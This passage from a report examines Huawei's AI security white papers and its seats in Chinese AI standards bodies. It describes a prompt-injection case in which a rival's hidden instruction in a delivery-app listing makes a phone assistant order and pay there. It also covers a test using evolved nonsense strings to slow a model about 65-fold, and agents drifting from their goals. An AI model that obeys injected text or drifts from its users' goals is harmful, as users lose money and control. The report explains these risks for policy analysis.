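$$4 \times 2 + 5 \times 3 = 23$$

Now let the TEE choose two secret factors, 2 and 3. It divides the weights by them, which gives (2, 5/3), and multiplies the inputs by them, which gives (4, 9). The factors cancel:

$$2 \times 4 + \tfrac{5}{3} \times 9 = 8 + 15 = 23$$

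Someone who reads the memory sees neither the original weights nor the original input. This toy version would be easy to break, because an attacker who submitted the input (1, 1) and saw it become (2, 3) would know both factors. A real system must also handle the steps in a neural network that aren't simple multiplication and addition. The paper doesn't give PMCC's actual transformation, so readers can't judge how well it resists such attacks. Huawei explains that the scrambling is tied to the individual chip, which prevents a thief from running the copied model on other hardware.

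PMCC would protect the hospital's scans and the developer's model from a dishonest administrator. It would not stop the model from missing tumours, because scrambling an inaccurate model does not correct its errors.

### Agents that drift and agents that obey strangers

The July paper comes closest to the accident problems of 2018 in its discussion of agents. China Unicom and its co-writers warn that an agent that plans for itself over a long period may gradually depart from its original goal, either because of an attack or, without any attacker, because of feedback from its environment.

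The remedies include recording every step from data access to the model's reasoning, regular audits, limits on sharing personal data with other companies' agents, and secure communication between agents. Records help people discover drift afterwards, but none of these measures makes an agent's goal more stable.

The September 2025 paper is entirely about agents. In it, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, China Telecom, Huawei and their partners sort the risks by stage: perceiving the environment, planning and deciding, learning and remembering, and carrying out the task. They recommend 33 measures and define who manages which risk at each layer. This applies the 2019 idea of shared responsibility to systems whose behaviour is harder to predict.

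Tang gives the example of a user who tells a phone assistant to order a pizza from a particular restaurant. A dishonest competitor has hidden an instruction in its own listing on the delivery app to order only there. The assistant reads the listing and, because it can't reliably distinguish the user's command from text on the screen, orders from the competitor. If the user allows small payments without a password, the payment goes through as well. The user has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to see how the shared responsibility model would divide the blame between the phone maker, the model's developer and the delivery app.

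### What Huawei's officers have said since 2025

Most of the other dangers in Tang's presentation also involve an attacker. In one test, against a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, an algorithm evolved strings of nonsense text that were slow to process. The model took 0.947 seconds to answer a random string and 61.742 seconds to answer an evolved one, about 65 times as long. An attacker who kept sending such strings could block the service for everybody else.

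Tang also advises companies to keep audit logs of AI decisions and plan for AI errors. But a sales slide in the same presentation advertises a Huawei machine for running DeepSeek's models on the customer's own premises, and lists as one advantage that customers can weaken the "review conditions" (審核條件), presumably the content filters, to make fuller use of the model. Under the 2019 responsibility model, the customer would be largely responsible for the consequences.

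Huawei's 2025 annual report is more formal and sets out six principles for AI: service to people, transparency, fairness, security and robustness, data governance with privacy, and traceability with accountability. Service to people has no direct counterpart among the seven objectives of 2019, and competence is no longer listed. The governance diagram still includes "shared responsibility" (责任共担). Huawei describes four defences for agents under attack: screening for high-risk training text, cautious safety alignment, detection of malicious prompts, and detection of abnormal plans. It uses them in its phone assistant and its self-managing telecom networks, but gives no test results for them.

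Huawei (2026) released the report on 31 March. In its opening letter, Meng Wanzhou, the rotating chairwoman, also known as Sabrina Meng, writes that AI may be the last technological revolution in human history. She calls it the most certain strategic opportunity of the next ten years or more.

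## Huawei's seats in Chinese AI standards bodies

Huawei also helps write China's AI standards, which have more force than white papers. Many of these standards are officially voluntary, but Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, compare them to regulation because they often fill in the details of a law and an auditor can check a company against them. A company can also collect royalties from everyone who follows a standard that includes its patented technology.

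### Three committees and two institutes

Three committees do most of the work on AI standards in China. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, handles AI security, including the security of training data and of generative AI services. TC28, the national committee for information technology, has a subcommittee, SC42, for AI in general, from basic hardware and software to large models and agents. The industry ministry has its own AI committee, which writes standards for the industries it oversees. This committee had eight working groups and more than 500 member organisations by November 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* ("Global AI Standards Development Report", 2025).

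Two research institutes under the same ministry handle administration and drafting. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) provides the secretariat for TC28 and SC42 and compiles white papers on standards. CAICT drafts voluntary commitments for companies through an industry alliance.

Huawei could have any of four roles in these bodies. Committee members review and vote on standards. Working-group leaders organise the experts who prepare them. Drafting units are the organisations that a standard lists as having helped write it. Co-authors of white papers contribute to documents that have no legal force. "Member" can also mean different things. SC42 had 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members in July 2025, according to the *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

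### You Fang's two committees

You Fang, the director of Huawei's standardisation department, holds both of the company's confirmed committee seats. When the industry ministry announced its 41-member AI committee in December 2024, TechNode, a technology news site, listed You Fang among the notable members, along with executives from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. This seat is closer to the subject of Huawei's white papers than the other, because the committee's remit includes risk management and in July 2025 it published a plan for standards on AI safety governance. You Fang's contribution to the plan, if any, is unknown.

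Huawei's other seat is on TC28, which began its fifth term on 29 May 2026. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* lists You Fang as member 81 of 114. The chairman is a vice-minister of industry, and three of the five vice-chairmen also come from the ministry. The other two come from the Central Military Commission and the agency that oversees the defence industry. ZTE, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and AMD also have seats, and Lenovo has two. A seat on TC28 therefore shows that a company matters in Chinese information technology, but it doesn't set Huawei apart from its competitors.

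It is unconfirmed whether anyone from Huawei is among SC42's 62 expert members, or whether the company has a seat on TC260 itself.

Wael Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, became chair in 2018 of SC42, the AI subcommittee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. China's own SC42 mirrors this subcommittee but is a separate body, so his post is not evidence that Huawei held a position there. Ding and colleagues call his appointment "a consolation of sorts" for China, because the American standards institute had won the contest to run the international subcommittee's secretariat. Chairs of ISO committees are supposed to act neutrally, so the post gave Huawei prestige and information more than control.

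### Working groups and drafting

There is no confirmed case of Huawei leading an SC42 working group. According to SESEC, CESI led the group for basic standards, which covers terminology and management systems, with deputies from Tsinghua University and Huawei's rival ZTE.

SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) names Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among the companies leading work on a standard called a "maturity model", which rates how well a business uses AI. It covers strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. SESEC reports that people in the field expect it to become an important benchmark and perhaps to affect competition. Huawei sells AI equipment to companies that would be rated, so it has a commercial interest in how the standard defines maturity.

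But this standard is about adopting AI and only indirectly about making it safe. People from Alibaba Cloud are the main drafters of SC42's proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI. They also contribute to an international standard on the same subject and used its structure for the Chinese draft, but they plan to rewrite most of the technical requirements for Chinese conditions. Many Chinese experts at the December 2025 meeting wanted to publish the national version first to gain an early advantage. Alibaba Cloud therefore has some influence over a safety standard, but there is no comparable evidence for Huawei.

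### White papers with dozens of authors

Huawei appears more often as a co-author. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) lists it fourth among 29 institutional authors. The paper names 75 people without giving their employers, so it doesn't identify Huawei's contributors. Huawei is tenth of 20 in the next edition, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* ("AI Security Standardization White Paper", 2023), which also gives no affiliations for the individual writers.

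CESI's white papers cover AI standards more generally. Huawei was one of 30 contributors to the 2018 edition and one of more than 50 to the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021), which lists them "in no particular order".

IBM's Chinese subsidiary contributed to all four of these papers without controlling Chinese AI policy, so Huawei's contributions don't show that Huawei controls it.

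The World Internet Conference report lists one Huawei contributor, Liu Jiaqi (柳嘉琪). Wei Kai of CAICT and John Higgins of an international AI governance association led the project. The writing team is listed separately and comes entirely from CAICT and the conference, so Liu probably didn't write the main text, but may have supplied material or commented on drafts.

### The industry alliance's safety commitments

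Huawei made more specific promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024, it was one of the first 17 companies to sign the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT did its drafting.

Under the six commitments, each company must put a named leader in charge of AI safety and set up a team to assess risks. It must have experts attack its models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming). It must protect its data, which includes detecting poisoned training data, and test its infrastructure for vulnerabilities. It must also tell the public what its models can and can't do, and research newer dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

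Huawei was already familiar with data poisoning, but the commitment on uncontrollable agents goes beyond attacks. Huawei's signature is evidence that it accepts this as a subject for research, though it may not have suggested the wording. The text sets no penalties for signatories that do nothing.

These promises were probably modelled on commitments that Western companies and a few others made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents. The main difference is that the Seoul companies promised to define dangerous thresholds and decide what to do if a model crossed them. The Chinese text includes only "realistic safety risk baselines", but has more on data, infrastructure and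 open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy.

According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report", 2026), 22 companies have now signed the commitments, and 18 disclosed in July 2025 what they were doing about them. It is unconfirmed whether Huawei was one of the 18. A later version, CnAISDA's *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, is made on behalf of the members of a national AI safety association. Huawei's position in the association is also unconfirmed.

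| Body | Huawei's role | Named person | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's AI committee | Committee member | You Fang | December 2024 | Current, if unchanged since the announcement | TechNode |
| TC28 | Committee member | You Fang | May 2026 | Current | SESEC |
| SC42 (Chinese) | Joint leader in drafting the maturity model | None | December 2025 | Current at that date | SESEC |
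| SC42 (Chinese) | Expert member or working-group leader | None | None | Unconfirmed | None |
| TC260 | Committee member | None | None | Unconfirmed | None |
| TC260 | Co-author of white papers | None identifiable | 2019 and 2023 | Past | TC260, TC260 |
| CESI | Co-author of white papers | None identifiable | 2018 and 2021 | Past | Ding and colleagues, CESI |
| AI Industry Alliance | Signatory of safety commitments | None | December 2024 | Current, if not withdrawn | China AI Industry Alliance |
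| World Internet Conference | Contributor to standards report | Liu Jiaqi | November 2025 | Past | World Internet Conference |
| International SC42 | Chair | Wael Diab | 2018 | Unconfirmed today | Ding and colleagues |

### Looking for Huawei's ideas in TC260's texts

If Huawei's seats and co-authorships give it influence, some of its ideas should appear in the committees' documents. Hardware protection is a good candidate, since Huawei's PMCC relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). TC260's 2019 white paper already contained a Huawei case study based on the same principle. On Huawei's phones, the TEE handles fingerprint and face recognition, from capturing the image to comparing it with the stored data. Other apps receive only the pass-or-fail result.

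TC260 published a favourite Huawei idea, isolated processor areas, in an appendix of company examples that also included cases from Baidu, Alibaba, IBM and others. This shows that Huawei had access to the committee, but not that the committee made the idea a requirement. Other chip designers had already offered isolated processor areas for years.

TC260's planned security framework for AI computing platforms would be a better test. The committee started work on it in 2022 and had a draft out for consultation by May 2023. The framework covers the security functions, mechanisms and modules a platform should have, and the interfaces through which other software uses them. Huawei sells such platforms, so it has the knowledge and the motive to take part. However, TC260's 2023 white paper describes the project without naming the organizations drafting it, and whether Huawei took part is unconfirmed.

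Huawei's layered defence is harder to trace, because much of it was common knowledge. Alibaba's case study in the 2019 white paper lists model distillation, adversarial training, detection of altered inputs and noise removal, almost the same methods Huawei had recommended against evasion attacks a year earlier. But Alibaba didn't need to get them from Huawei, because both companies could read the same research.

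Huawei's 2018 claim that opacity is the root cause of insecurity is more distinctive and makes a fairer test. TC260's 2023 white paper, which Huawei co-wrote, also describes poor explainability as a problem, but because people can't trust decisions they don't understand, which limits the use of AI in courts and lending. It attributes unreliable models to training data that can't cover every real situation. It doesn't include Huawei's claim, so either Huawei didn't press the point or its co-authors weren't persuaded.

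The same white paper's section on ideological security warns that models built around foreign values could do harm in China. Like similar passages in the July 2025 paper, it reflects regulators' concerns more than Huawei's.

Huawei's role is also unconfirmed in TC260's most prominent text on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), and in version 2.0, which followed in September 2025. According to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), TC260 issued the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had announced in October 2023.

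### Do companies or ministries decide?

According to the World Internet Conference report, companies are quickly moving from following rules to shaping them. It gives Huawei as an example, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba and iFlytek, because they regularly send experts to standards bodies. Huawei, Alibaba and iFlytek all contributed to the report, so they are partly describing themselves. Ding and colleagues offer some independent support, having found that most of the drafters of CESI's 2018 white paper came from the private sector and that the kind of civil society groups active in American debates were absent. Officials also say they want companies involved. At TC28's May 2026 meeting, the chairman promised to support businesses in leading important standards, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026).

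There is stronger evidence that ministries set the agenda. The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), issued by five government bodies, called for specific standards across the whole field. The industry ministry's 2024 guidelines, now SC42's main guiding document, required at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. Some standards exist to support particular regulations, as SC42's three national standards for large language models do for the rules on deepfakes and generative AI. A company that helps write such a standard can influence how compliance is measured, but it can't remove the regulation.

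The two views are compatible. Ministries seem to decide which subjects need a standard and what it should achieve, while companies supply much of the technical content. If so, Huawei probably has the most influence over standards for chips and computing platforms, where officials depend on the manufacturers' knowledge, and the least over questions such as which political content a model must refuse.

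It is harder to tell whether the industry alliance represents companies or the government. Singer reports that its working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Officials from CAICT, the ministry's institute, led the working groups, so a proposal from the alliance may have started with a company, or with an official who wanted companies to endorse it.

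The public documents can't show whether Huawei influenced the standards. A roster proves that You Fang had a seat on a certain date, and a list of drafting units would prove that Huawei helped write a standard. To prove influence, a researcher would need a clause that Huawei proposed, that others opposed or hadn't thought of, and that remained in the published text. Successive drafts and the committee's comment records would be the places to look.
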